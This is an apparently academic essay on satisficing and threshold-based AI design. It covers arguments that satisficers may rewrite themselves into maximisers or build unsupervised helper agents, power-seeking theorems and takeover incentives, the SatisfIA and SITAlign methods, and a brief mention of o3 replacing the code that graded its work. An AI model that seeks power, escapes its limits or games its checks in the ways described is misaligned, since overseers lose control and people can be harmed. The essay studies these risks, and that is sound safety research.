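In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker defends the threshold against Bradley's complaint that a satisficer has no reason to reject the best option. Tucker replies that a reason can justify a choice without requiring it. Suppose you can have a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being or one with 9,000,001. The 9,000,000 units are an excellent reason to choose the first life. The extra unit would justify choosing the second, but on Tucker's view it doesn't oblige you to, because you are already well off. Critics of satisficing assume that a reason to choose the better option always obliges you to choose it unless something weighs against it, and Tucker finds that they hardly defend this assumption.

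This argument is persuasive about a choice that affects only your own life, but much less so about Bob, who loses everything when someone else settles for good enough. Tucker claims to have shown only that the main objections to satisficing fail, not that satisficing is right.

A moral theory can leave several actions permissible because people can use their own tastes and plans to choose among them. An artificial agent whose whole objective is the threshold has nothing comparable, so permitting several actions doesn't determine which one it will take.

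The strongest reply moves the threshold from outcomes to the burden on the person acting. Chappell argues for this in *Willpower Satisficing* (2019) because people may do less than the best only when doing better would ask too much of them. On this view, an action is permissible if and only if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the action itself. Chappell measures burdens by willpower. If you set up a large donation while sleepwalking, leaving it in place may take less willpower than deciding to make it would have, although it costs the same.

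In a rescue case by the philosopher Joe Horton, two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is too much to demand. But it would be wrong to save only one child, because saving both is no more burdensome. By the same reasoning, it is wrong to reduce someone from 20 to 9 when leaving them at 20 is no harder.

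Chappell's reply answers Bradley's objection as stated, but Slater shows that the objection returns if we change the case slightly. If saving the second child also means catching a cold, saving both is slightly more burdensome than saving one, so Chappell's rule permits you to lose your arms and leave the second child to die. Slater describes the general form of such cases, in which one option takes five points of effort and does 10 units of good, while another takes slightly more effort and does 10,000.

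Weber responds by dropping the fixed limit on burdens and comparing the extra good with the extra burden:

$$\frac{\text{goodness}(a)-\text{goodness}(b)}{\text{burden}(a)-\text{burden}(b)}$$

If this ratio is high enough, you may not choose $b$ when you could choose the better but more burdensome $a$. In Slater's recipe, if the better option takes six points of effort, one extra point produces 9,990 more units of good, so you have to take it. Weber's rule also excuses you from going out in bad weather to give a neighbour a spare bouquet, which Chappell's would require. But Weber's rule still needs a cut-off for the ratio, and it has a problem that Slater raised for a similar proposal. Someone who hates Bob may find it very hard to push the sandbag instead of shooting him, so if burdens are a matter of willpower, that hatred counts in favour of the murder.

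For an artificial agent, the burden could be anything its designers want to limit, such as money, energy or side effects. Chappell's condition would then stop the agent from taking away a person's surplus whenever leaving them alone was no more burdensome. But the agent would also have to find the highest score available at each level of burden, and if the score were a flawed proxy, that search would bring back the danger the threshold was meant to reduce. A narrower condition would only forbid the agent from leaving the person worse off than if it had done nothing. That would protect the person at 20 without pushing the agent to raise anyone's score further, though the designers would have to decide what "doing nothing" means for an agent that already runs part of the person's life.

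## Whether a threshold stops an agent from maximising or seeking power

Designers could choose one of these rules and still get an agent that follows another, because a capable agent may be able to rewrite its own program or build a second agent to do its work. Or the agent may keep its threshold but gather far more power than anyone expected it to need.

### Rewriting itself as a maximiser

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to improve itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximiser. Armstrong's satisficer follows the average rule, so it accepts any policy with a high enough expected utility. The argument starts from an inequality:

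$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximiser of } U \text{ exists}] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

This holds because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes settles for another. If a satisficer knows a strategy that would reach its target, it could also reach the target by becoming a maximiser, which could carry out the same strategy or find a better one. When the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself as a maximiser is simple, the rewrite is the easier route. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers can ban every version of this trick.

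Armstrong allows one exception to the inequality, which could matter a lot in practice. It may not hold if other agents penalise maximisers. If engineers switch off every maximiser they find, an agent that becomes one is less likely to reach its target. A reader added that a satisficer might similarly avoid taking over the world because modest demands provoke less opposition.

The step about ease is the weakest. The average rule gives an agent no preference for easy strategies, so the argument shows that a satisficer may rewrite itself, but not that it will. One reader asked why it would do so if its prospects were already good enough. The reply was that becoming a maximiser is sure to meet the target, while staying a satisficer might not.

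Another reader described a game show in which staying a satisficer falls short. Sally's target is an expected 9 paperclips. The show opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, while a maximiser would hold out for the 10. Before the toss, her prospects are

$$\text{satisficer: } \tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac12\cdot 9 = 8.5 \qquad\qquad \text{maximiser: } \tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac12\cdot 10 = 9$$

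Only the maximiser reaches the target, so Sally rewrites herself.

Her problem comes from deciding one step at a time. If she could commit to a whole policy before the toss, she could plan to turn down the 9 without rewriting anything. She would then act like a maximiser, because only the best policy reaches her target expected value of 9. If her target were 8.8, she could plan to turn down the 9 only 60% of the time, and at 8.5 she could always take it. So a satisficer that plans ahead has to behave like a maximiser only when its target is as high as the best it can achieve.

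The capped rule removes Sally's reason to change. Ten paperclips count as 9, so she expects 8.5 either way and is indifferent. In other cases, a capped agent already maximises its capped score but would lose by becoming an uncapped maximiser. Suppose it can have 20 paperclips for certain or a 90% chance of an astronomical number. With a cap of 9, the certain option is worth 9 and the gamble only 8.1, but an uncapped maximiser would take the gamble.

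### An upper limit and several targets

An agent that must keep its expected utility between two bounds can have a reason not to become a maximiser. Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes such an agent, which will see two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and receive utility equal to the number it picks. Picking at random gives an expected utility of 1/2, and always picking the larger number gives 2/3. If the bounds are just below and just above 1/2, the agent can pick at random, but it can't become a maximiser, because 2/3 is above the upper bound.

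Armstrong presented this design as an oddity with no direct use. When nothing is uncertain, the agent can still turn itself into a maximiser of a different score, which is 1 inside the bounds and 0 outside. It may also prefer not to look at the numbers before committing itself, because if both are 0.9, every remaining choice is out of bounds.

An upper limit would also be a bad way to look after people. If the agent had to keep a person's expected score between 9 and 12, it would have to hold back someone who would reach 20 without its help. The average rule allows the agent to do this but doesn't require it.

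An agent that serves many people has many thresholds, and one reader of Armstrong's 2011 post suggested that this might offer some protection, since maximising one thing could leave too little of another. The reply was that several targets can be combined into one. For satisfaction scores, the combined quantity would be the smallest margin by which anyone clears their threshold:

$$\min_i\,(s_i - t_i)$$

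The agent could then build a maximiser of that. The reader answered that such a maximiser would at least be more constrained. If it had to keep hundreds of things above their thresholds, it could not easily neglect whatever those things depended on. This seems right for food or clean air, which affect almost everybody's score, but the constraint does nothing for people whose scores the designers left out.

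### Building a helper

An agent that can't edit its own code might get the same result by building a second agent. Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that a satisficer could meet its target by building a maximiser to gather resources, and that this helper might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had stopped. A helper that made paperclips and copies of itself would be dangerous even if it weren't a maximiser.

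Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, develop this worry on the book's website. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they imagine a person who hates work and sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind to do it all. A lazy AI would have no qualms about building such a mind, or about removing its own laziness if that took little effort. Even an agent that doesn't dislike work, and just wants the job done, may build a helper instead of doing the job itself if the two are about equally easy.

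Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could prevent this. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that practice problems penalising an AI for doing more than a task requires would produce only a superficial change, which wouldn't survive in an AI capable of curing cancer. In their view, a mind that pushes the world in one direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, never too much, and never builds anything that pushes harder. They also expect that companies won't try such training, because lazy AI is less profitable.

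Yudkowsky and Soares say that past research on the problem suggests this, but they offer no proof or experiment. Their comparison with a lazy person also leaves out the difficulty of making sure that a tireless servant wants the right things, which is the problem the AI's own designers faced. A satisficer that doubted it could control a maximiser would see a risk of missing its threshold, but that would give it a reason to avoid only helpers that might fail at the task. It could still accept a helper that reliably met the threshold and did great damage elsewhere.

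### The certainty problem

An agent can also go to extremes without changing its objective or building anything new. Suppose it follows the probability rule and has a 10% chance of failing, and each check it makes halves that chance. After $k$ checks, its chance of success is

$$1 - 0.1\times 2^{-k}$$

and one more check would add $0.05\times 2^{-k}$. This gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so if nothing else counts, the agent always does better by checking again. The same goes for the capped rule.

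If the agent runs out of useful checks, it can add safeguards, which may be more harmful. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint one particular car red. It could still spend energy making extra sure that the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

Designers could penalise each check. If the penalty equals a 0.1-percentage-point loss in the chance of success, the agent in the example stops after six checks. But the penalty has to include harm to other people, or the agent will give that harm no weight. Designers could instead use a filter rule that accepts any policy with at least a 99% chance of success. Four checks are then enough, but the rule also accepts a policy with a million checks and an armed guard.

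Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a single unsatiated preference is enough to make an agent want everything. People's desire for oxygen is satiable, since nobody with enough air stockpiles canisters, but their desire to improve the world isn't, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. If an AI with many complex goals has even one that it can't completely satisfy, can't be sure it has achieved, or wants to defend forever, it will prefer to spend all remaining resources on that goal. Even if all its goals were satiable, they might still require a whole solar system, and the AI might see people as a threat because they could build a rival.

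The claim about adding preferences is correct. An agent whose utility is a capped score plus even a tiny weight on something uncapped will put every spare resource into the uncapped part once the score reaches its cap. But an agent that always prefers more won't necessarily take risks to get it.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an agent that values every extra dollar yet turns down a good chance of owning the universe. Its utility from a wealth of $w$ dollars is $1-e^{-0.01w}$, which keeps rising but never reaches 1. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it cooperates instead, there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it $x$ dollars as promised. Takeover is worth at most 0.5, so the agent prefers to cooperate if

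$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x > 100\ln 51 \approx 393$$

A promise of $394 is therefore enough. An agent with a capped score would choose similarly, because most of what it could win by taking over would be above its cap. But this protection disappears if the agent is more confident of winning than of being paid, as an extremely powerful AI might be.

The same calculation shows that low thresholds can be dangerous. When a small amount is enough, a satisficer picks the surest way to get it, which may be dishonest. With a threshold of $10, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An agent that is too risk-averse would make the same choice.

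*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers give an AI whatever it wants that they can easily provide, such as a high reward on each task, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. But if 90% of an AI's motives are easy to satisfy and 10% are ambitious, satisfying the easy ones leaves it to act mostly on the ambitious ones, though it would still want to avoid getting caught and losing its rewards.

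### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Many ways of reaching a threshold may require power, even if the agent neither modifies itself nor pursues certainty. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Going right counts as seeking power in the paper's sense because it keeps more options open.

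They call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing the goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Let $A$ contain only the ghost, let $B$ contain the two fruits, and let $p(A \mid u)$ be the probability that an agent with utility function $u$ ends up in $A$. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a way $\phi$ of swapping the utilities of outcomes such that, for every $u$,

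$$p(A \mid u) > p(B \mid u) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(B \mid \phi\cdot u) > p(A \mid \phi\cdot u)$$

Whenever the agent favours death, swapping death's utility with that of either the cherry or the apple makes it favour fruit. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if $n$ such swaps exist and always lead to different utility functions, then for any goal, at least $n$ times as many of its rearrangements favour $B$ as favour $A$.

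The paper's satisficer chooses with equal probability among the outcomes that meet its threshold. The appendix considers three outcomes with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order, and a threshold of 3. The table compares this satisficer with a maximiser.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1 |
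| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1/2 |

The satisficer strictly favours survival in two cases, is evenly split in four and never favours death. This fits the theorem's "most" only because the theorem ignores ties; two cases out of six is not a majority. The average survival rate is more informative. It is two thirds for both agents, and would be the same for an agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random. By symmetry, the satisficer's average is two thirds at any threshold that at least one outcome meets. If 99 outcomes required survival and one didn't, the average would be 99%. Lowering the threshold therefore makes this kind of satisficer no less likely to seek power, averaged over all the ways of assigning the utilities.

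The result covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes. It doesn't cover an agent that also prefers low-effort or familiar policies, or one that weights its random choice towards ordinary human behaviour, as quantilizers do. It also applies only to agents able to bring about the outcome they choose. An agent that chose a final outcome of Pac-Man at random and steered towards it would usually have to survive first, but one that pressed the controls at random would soon die.

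Turner and Tadepalli make the same point with another game, Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. Changing the rewards could redirect an algorithm that explored better to treasure in other rooms. They expect more capable training methods to be easier to retarget and therefore to produce stronger tendencies to seek power. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world.

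### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised this line of argument in two papers, which concentrate on an earlier theorem by Turner and others about optimal agents, though he expects many of the objections to apply to the later results as well. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the theorems don't establish that AI threatens humanity. That would require showing that agents will want power strongly enough to disempower everyone permanently. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. The theorems show only that agents tend to keep their options open, as Pac-Man does when he avoids a ghost to reach the fruit.

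This objection is especially strong for satisficers with modest thresholds, which may need only a little power. It doesn't apply to Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer, however, because that satisficer has no preference for the acceptable outcomes that require the least power. If most acceptable outcomes require a lot of power, it will usually pick one that does.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the method of counting states. Suppose designers replace an agent's single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either this is true, and designers have a simple way to prevent harm, or a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, and we learn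 little from counting states. The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If we divide death into three outcomes, according to where in the maze it happens, the average chance of survival drops from two thirds to two fifths, although the game hasn't changed.

Thorstad also denies that we can learn how an agent will behave by rearranging the utilities in its goal. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped. But that person couldn't easily have ended up with the swapped values, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options doesn't make helping her any less likely. Human designers likewise don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling utilities.

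This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the theorem as a forecast. How much it should reassure us depends on how reliably training gives AI systems decent goals, and Thorstad's evidence on this is thin. GPT-4o refused, giving moral reasons, when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do while pursuing a task, when it may behave as OpenAI's o3 did in replacing the code that graded its work.

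Thorstad suggests that designers could also bound an agent's utility, or tell it to ignore any action that people are too likely to judge morally catastrophic. The second idea puts a threshold on actions instead of results, and would rule out building a dangerous helper if the agent accurately predicted how people would judge it. But an agent searching for actions that pass this test would tend to find ones whose danger it had underestimated.

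Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defending the claim that power is useful for most goals but arguing that the claim often fails to predict what an agent will do. Unless we know the agent's goals, we often can't say which option gives it more power, since more money may suit one goal and more allies another. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

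Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which is true of agents that follow the capped and probability rules but not of those that follow the average rule. An agent under the probability rule seeks power only if that makes success more likely. If it has a 99% chance of bringing someone up to their threshold while people remain in charge, and a 98% chance if it tries to seize control, it will leave people in charge. If trying to seize control would raise its chance to 99.9%, it will try, however low the threshold is.

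## Agents planned or trained to stay within an acceptable range

Some researchers have tried to avoid both the power-seeking of the probability rule and the undefined behaviour of the average rule by designing agents that aim for a range of results and choose cautiously among ways to reach it. Others have given thresholds to learning systems, including language models, and recorded what the systems did.

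### Aspirations in place of an objective

SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig helped to start, builds on Heitzig's case against optimisation. Its members also assume that designers should write the agent's decision procedure by hand, because nobody can verify in advance a procedure that emerges from training. That excludes any agent that consists of one large trained network. The project's agents instead have a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to, and a separate algorithm that chooses. (Heitzig has since worked on a different design, described in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which softly maximises a measure of people's power.)

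The project's members acknowledge that an agent forbidden to maximise might still get another agent to do it, but their work doesn't address this problem.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the most complete version of the algorithm. Their agent keeps track of several *metrics*, such as the number of apples bought, the number of oranges bought and the money spent. None of these is something to push as high as possible. The user specifies an *aspiration set*, which contains every combination of expected totals that the user would accept. For an order of ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each, with $o$ oranges, $a$ apples and a cost of $c$, the set is

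$$\{(o,a,c) : o,a\ge 0,\ \ c\le o+a=10\}$$

An aspiration set has to be convex, which means any average of two acceptable results is also acceptable. A user who wants either ten apples or ten oranges, but no mixture, can't express that as an aspiration set over these metrics.

### One metric and a target of 6

Suppose there is only one metric and the agent has two actions, which yield 2 and 10. The user wants an expected total of exactly 6. If the agent takes the action worth 10 with probability $p$, it needs

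$$10p + 2(1-p) = 6 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p=\tfrac12$$

so it tosses a fair coin. It never actually gets 6, because the aspiration concerns only the expected total.

The coin toss also has a weakness. The agent takes the action a maximiser would choose half the time, and if the only way to get 10 is to do something terrible, a 50% chance of it is still worrying. The design looks better when there are more actions to choose from. Suppose a third action yields 7 and seems the safest of the three. The agent can then take it 80% of the time and the action worth 2 the other 20%, since $0.8\times 7+0.2\times 2=6$. A wide aspiration gives the agent more room to be careful. If the user accepts anything from 5 to 7, the agent can take the safe action every time.

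A satisficer under the average rule is the special case where the range runs from the threshold to the highest total the agent could achieve. Dima and colleagues note that even this agent may later aim for ranges that end below the maximum, because their algorithm can shrink the range as it runs.

### Passing the aspiration forward

Most tasks take many steps, and chance intervenes between them. The agent therefore begins by working out what is still possible. The *feasibility set* $\mathcal{V}(s)$ of a state $s$ contains every expected future total that some policy could achieve from there. The feasibility set $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ does the same for taking action $a$ in that state. The agent calculates them backwards from the end of the task, where nothing more can happen and the only possible future total is zero:

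$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(f(s,a,s')+\mathcal{V}(s')\bigr)$$

$P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $f$ is the change in the metrics during that transition. The set $\mathcal{V}(s)$ contains everything the agent can get by choosing among its actions with some set of probabilities.

Once it has these sets, the agent repeats four steps:

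1. It starts in a state with an aspiration that is feasible there.
2. It gives each candidate action an aspiration of its own, feasible for that action, and picks probabilities such that the average of these aspirations lies inside the state's aspiration.
3. It draws an action at random with those probabilities.
4. It gives each state that might come next an aspiration, such that these average out to something inside the action's aspiration once it counts the change in the metrics. Then it acts, sees where it has landed, and starts again with that state's aspiration.

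An agent has an action that is equally likely to lead to a bad state or a good state. The agent can still get any expected total from 0 to 8 from the bad state and any from 4 to 12 from the good state, so the action's feasibility set runs from 2 to 10. An aspiration of 6 is halfway along that range. The agent then aims for the halfway point in whichever state it reaches, which is 4 in the bad state and 8 in the good state. These average to 6. If the aspiration is a range from 5 to 7, it becomes 3 to 5 in the bad state and 7 to 9 in the good state.

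The four steps would also allow the agent to aim for 6 in both states. Under the method Dima and colleagues chose, the agent instead raises its target after good luck, when a person might relax. That hardly matters for fruit, but it would matter if the metric were how well somebody's treatment went.

With several metrics, feasibility sets can have complicated shapes. The algorithm replaces each one with a simpler shape inside it, a triangle for two metrics or a tetrahedron for three. For $d$ metrics the shape has $d+1$ corners, each the expected result of one *reference policy*. With one metric, the reference policies are the one that minimises the metric and the one that maximises it. The agent therefore has to compute the maximising policy, even though it never aims to follow it. If someone tampered with the agent, or a bug replaced the aspiration with the top of the range, the agent would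 already have computed the dangerous policy.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will lie in the aspiration set whenever that set initially overlaps the shape formed by the reference policies. Each step keeps the aspiration feasible, and each set of aspirations averages back into the one before it. They also prove that suitable reference policies exist for every feasible aspiration.

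The proof assumes that the agent knows every state, every transition probability and its own current state. It also assumes that the task ends and that the agent never returns to a state it has left, though designers can meet the second condition by including the time in the state. If the world model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. These are strong assumptions for an agent that deals with people, because nobody can list people's reactions with exact probabilities.

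The calculation's preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions, but that number can increase exponentially with the number of steps. In the test problems that Dima and colleagues used, each state offered two actions and each action had two possible results, so ten steps led to $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible endings. Twenty steps would lead to about a trillion. The researchers suggest that learning methods could estimate the reference policies in larger problems, and mention encouraging preliminary results with one metric.

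### One metric per person

Dima and colleagues don't apply their algorithm to groups of people, but one could do so by letting each metric be one person's satisfaction score and having the aspiration set require $\mathbb{E}[s_i]\ge t_i$ for everyone. Suppose one policy gives Ann 12 and Ben 4, another gives Ann 4 and Ben 12, and each person has a threshold of 7. Neither policy meets both thresholds. If the agent follows the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise, Ann's expected score is $4+8p$ and Ben's is $12-8p$, so any $p$ from 3/8 to 5/8 meets the aspiration, even though one of them will certainly end up with 4.

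Designers could write a stricter aspiration by using metrics that record whether an event happens. Ann's metric would be 1 if she ends up at 7 or more and 0 otherwise, so its expected value would be the probability that she is satisfied. The aspiration set could then include only probabilities of at least 95% for each person. That is impossible in this example because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

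The algorithm can't proceed if the aspiration is impossible to meet. For example, Ann and Ben might each have an expected-score threshold of 9 when both thresholds can't be met together. The algorithm can usefully detect this conflict before the agent acts, but somebody still has to decide which threshold to lower.

Computation also becomes harder as the number of people grows. The aspiration set must be bounded, so each person needs an upper limit as well as a threshold. With 20 people, these separate ranges form a box with $2^{20}$ corners, more than a million, and the bound on the computing time for each step grows with the number of corners. Replacing the separate upper limits with one limit on the group's total score reduces the number of corners to 21. That seems workable for a hospital ward, but probably not for a city.

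### Choosing among acceptable actions

Designers can choose how the agent picks one candidate action, and the algorithm then makes that action as probable as the aspiration allows. Dima and colleagues want designers to use this choice to improve safety. They see some value in picking at random, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

They also suggest that the agent prefer results with low variance. This would count against a long shot like the one that gives 10,000 with probability 0.001. Its expected score of 10 would satisfy an aspiration of 9 to 12, but its standard deviation is about 316.

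A more unusual criterion is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. For each state the agent calculates the highest possible Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, of everything that follows:

$$H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)}$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the unpredictability still to come after action $a$. A state with two possible actions, each with one certain and final result, has a potential of $\log 2\approx 0.7$. With a thousand such actions it is about 6.9. An agent that avoids states with a high potential will avoid some kinds of power.

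However, the measure counts possible futures regardless of what happens in them. A warehouse robot that could arrange its shelves in a thousand harmless ways scores 6.9, while a machine that could either do nothing or kill everyone scores 0.7. David Thorstad's objection to counting states when predicting whether agents seek power also applies here, because the score depends on how finely the designers divide the world into states.

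The agent could also stay close to a default policy learned from watching people do similar tasks. This is probably the most practical of the criteria, though it is less useful for tasks that people have never done.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these measures outright, because that would be optimisation again. Instead the agent adds up weighted risk measures $g_j(a)$ for each action and chooses with probability proportional to

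$$\exp\Bigl(-\beta\sum_j \alpha_j\, g_j(a)\Bigr)$$

When $\beta$ is zero the agent chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is very large it nearly always takes the action with the lowest measured risk. The paper gives no method for setting $\beta$ or the weights $\alpha_j$, though much of the agent's behaviour would depend on these values.

The paper offers only arguments for the algorithm's safety, and none of its experiments test whether these criteria prevent harm. The numerical tests measure how many attempts the agent needs to find its reference policies. Dima and colleagues ran 1,000 random problems for each number of metrics from one to eight, and the average stayed below $2d+1$ for $d$ metrics, or 17 for eight. These results support their claim that the algorithm is practical to run.

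### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, relies mainly on random choice for protection. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things a human assistant might do and how often. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how common each action is in the base distribution.

Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ of actions limits the danger, because it makes any given action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If one human action in 100,000 is disastrous, an agent that picks from the top 1% has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, even if its utility function ranks the disastrous action highest, in which case a maximiser would always take it.

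A quantilizer has no threshold for what is good enough, so one that picks from the top 1% of actions does so whether all of them are good enough or none is. Its protection also weakens over many steps. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of three steps can make a harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as likely. Choosing once among complete policies would avoid this, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and SatisfIA's researchers consider this approach impractical in complex environments.

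### When a learning agent's target is out of reach

A planner that knows its environment can calculate whether an aspiration is feasible. An agent that has to learn by trial and error can't, and if the threshold turns out to be too high, it may never stop searching. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* analyses such an agent as it plays slot machines. It gives each machine the value

$$I_i=\rho_i\,(\bar r_i-S)$$

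and plays the machine with the highest value. Here $\bar r_i$ is the machine's average payout so far, $S$ is the threshold, and $\rho_i$ is the share of all plays that the machine has had.

Suppose one machine pays out 90% of the time and another 50%. With $S=0.7$, the better machine has a positive value that grows as its share of plays grows, so the agent settles on it. With $S=1$, both values are negative. Playing a machine more often makes its value worse, so the agent keeps going back to the one it has neglected. The shares settle where the two values are equal:

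$$0.1\,\rho_1=0.5\,\rho_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho_1=\tfrac56,\ \ \rho_2=\tfrac16$$

The agent therefore makes one play in six on the worse machine for ever. Over 600 plays that costs about 40 payouts.

In simulations with eight machines and a threshold of 1, this agent's losses, compared with always playing the best machine, kept growing steadily. They were much lower when the agent could reduce its threshold based on the evidence. But the reduced threshold approaches the best machine's observed average, so eventually only the best machine meets it and the agent is maximising. Another method in the same comparison, SAT-UCB⁺, switches to maximising more directly, by using a standard rule for finding the best machine if none seems to meet the threshold.

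If the machines were treatments and the payouts a patient's recovery, an agent that explored endlessly would keep going back to treatments that work badly because even the best one falls below the threshold. It seems clear that the agent should stop exploring, but a threshold alone won't make it stop.

### Thresholds on a language model's answers

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) applies thresholds to language models. Its method, SITAlign, filters a model's answers using a main criterion, such as helpfulness, and thresholds on other criteria, such as harmlessness. The thresholds apply to criteria, not people, so the method doesn't weigh one user's satisfaction against another's.

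SITAlign works while the model is writing, without retraining it. A language model produces text one *token*, or piece of a word, at a time. At each point SITAlign takes the ten most likely next tokens and estimates how the finished answer would score on each criterion if the model continued from there. It then looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[Q_1]-\beta_1 D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q_i]\ge \beta_i\ \text{ for } i=2,\dots,N$$

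$Q_1$ is the predicted score on the main criterion, the other $Q_i$ are the predicted scores on the criteria with thresholds $\beta_i$, and $D$ is a penalty for departing from the model's usual probabilities $\pi_0$. The solution multiplies each token's usual probability by

$$\exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\beta_1}\sum_i\lambda_i Q_i\Bigr)$$

The weight $\lambda_1$ is always 1. Each of the other weights is zero if its threshold makes no difference to the solution, so harmlessness gets no weight when the most helpful answers are already harmless enough. Finding the exact weights for every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them with a single formula.

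To show that a threshold makes sense, Chehade and colleagues scored answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0 and asked GPT-4 to judge the same answers. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. So a score of −12 seems to be enough, though an agent that aimed no higher would still give some harmful answers.

Chehade and colleagues then tested SITAlign on three tasks, each with a different model of about seven billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to compare its answers with a baseline model's and measured the win-tie rate, which is how often SITAlign's answers were at least as good. They set the threshold at a win-tie rate of 50% for harmlessness, humour and faithfulness to a source text. On the task that combined helpfulness with harmlessness, SITAlign met this threshold and beat a leading method that maximises a weighted average by 22.3% on helpfulness. With humour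 as the second criterion, the advantage was about 10%. The weighted-average method did better on the criteria that had thresholds, as one would expect, since SITAlign isn't designed to exceed them.

A 50% win-tie rate is a weak standard for harmlessness. An answer can be as harmless as the baseline model's and still be harmful, and up to half the answers can be more harmful than the baseline's. When Chehade and colleagues raised the threshold, harmlessness improved a little and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell. This supports their view that maximising harmlessness has little point, at least as far as their scoring model can measure it.

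*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* also gives two bounds on how far SITAlign can fall short of the ideal solution. One is small when the ideal answers would resemble the model's usual ones. The other accounts for the approximate weights, and it grows with the thresholds but disappears when no threshold has any effect. Both bounds apply to the sum of the main score and the weighted margins on the other criteria. A good main score can offset a missed threshold in that sum, so the bounds don't guarantee that SITAlign meets its thresholds. Even if it does meet them, some answers could fall well below them, because the thresholds apply to expected scores.

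SITAlign still maximises its main criterion, restrained mostly by the penalty for unusual text. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether thresholds would stop a model from exploiting flaws in the scoring, and preventing this is the main reason for wanting AI systems to satisfice.

### Language models asked to keep something in range

Living things have to keep many quantities, such as body temperature, within a range, a process called *homeostasis*. Roland Pihlakas has argued that AI systems should have several goals of this kind, because a goal that the agent can overshoot gives it no reason to go to extremes. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could pursue such goals over a long period.

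The experiments used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and each test ran ten times per model for 100 steps. In the simplest test, the model had to keep a number near a target by choosing how much to add at each step, while random changes moved the number up and down. The model earned a point for each unit it added, but if the number was more than 10 away from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. It could see the rules, its earlier actions and each type of reward. Both models largely succeeded in this test.

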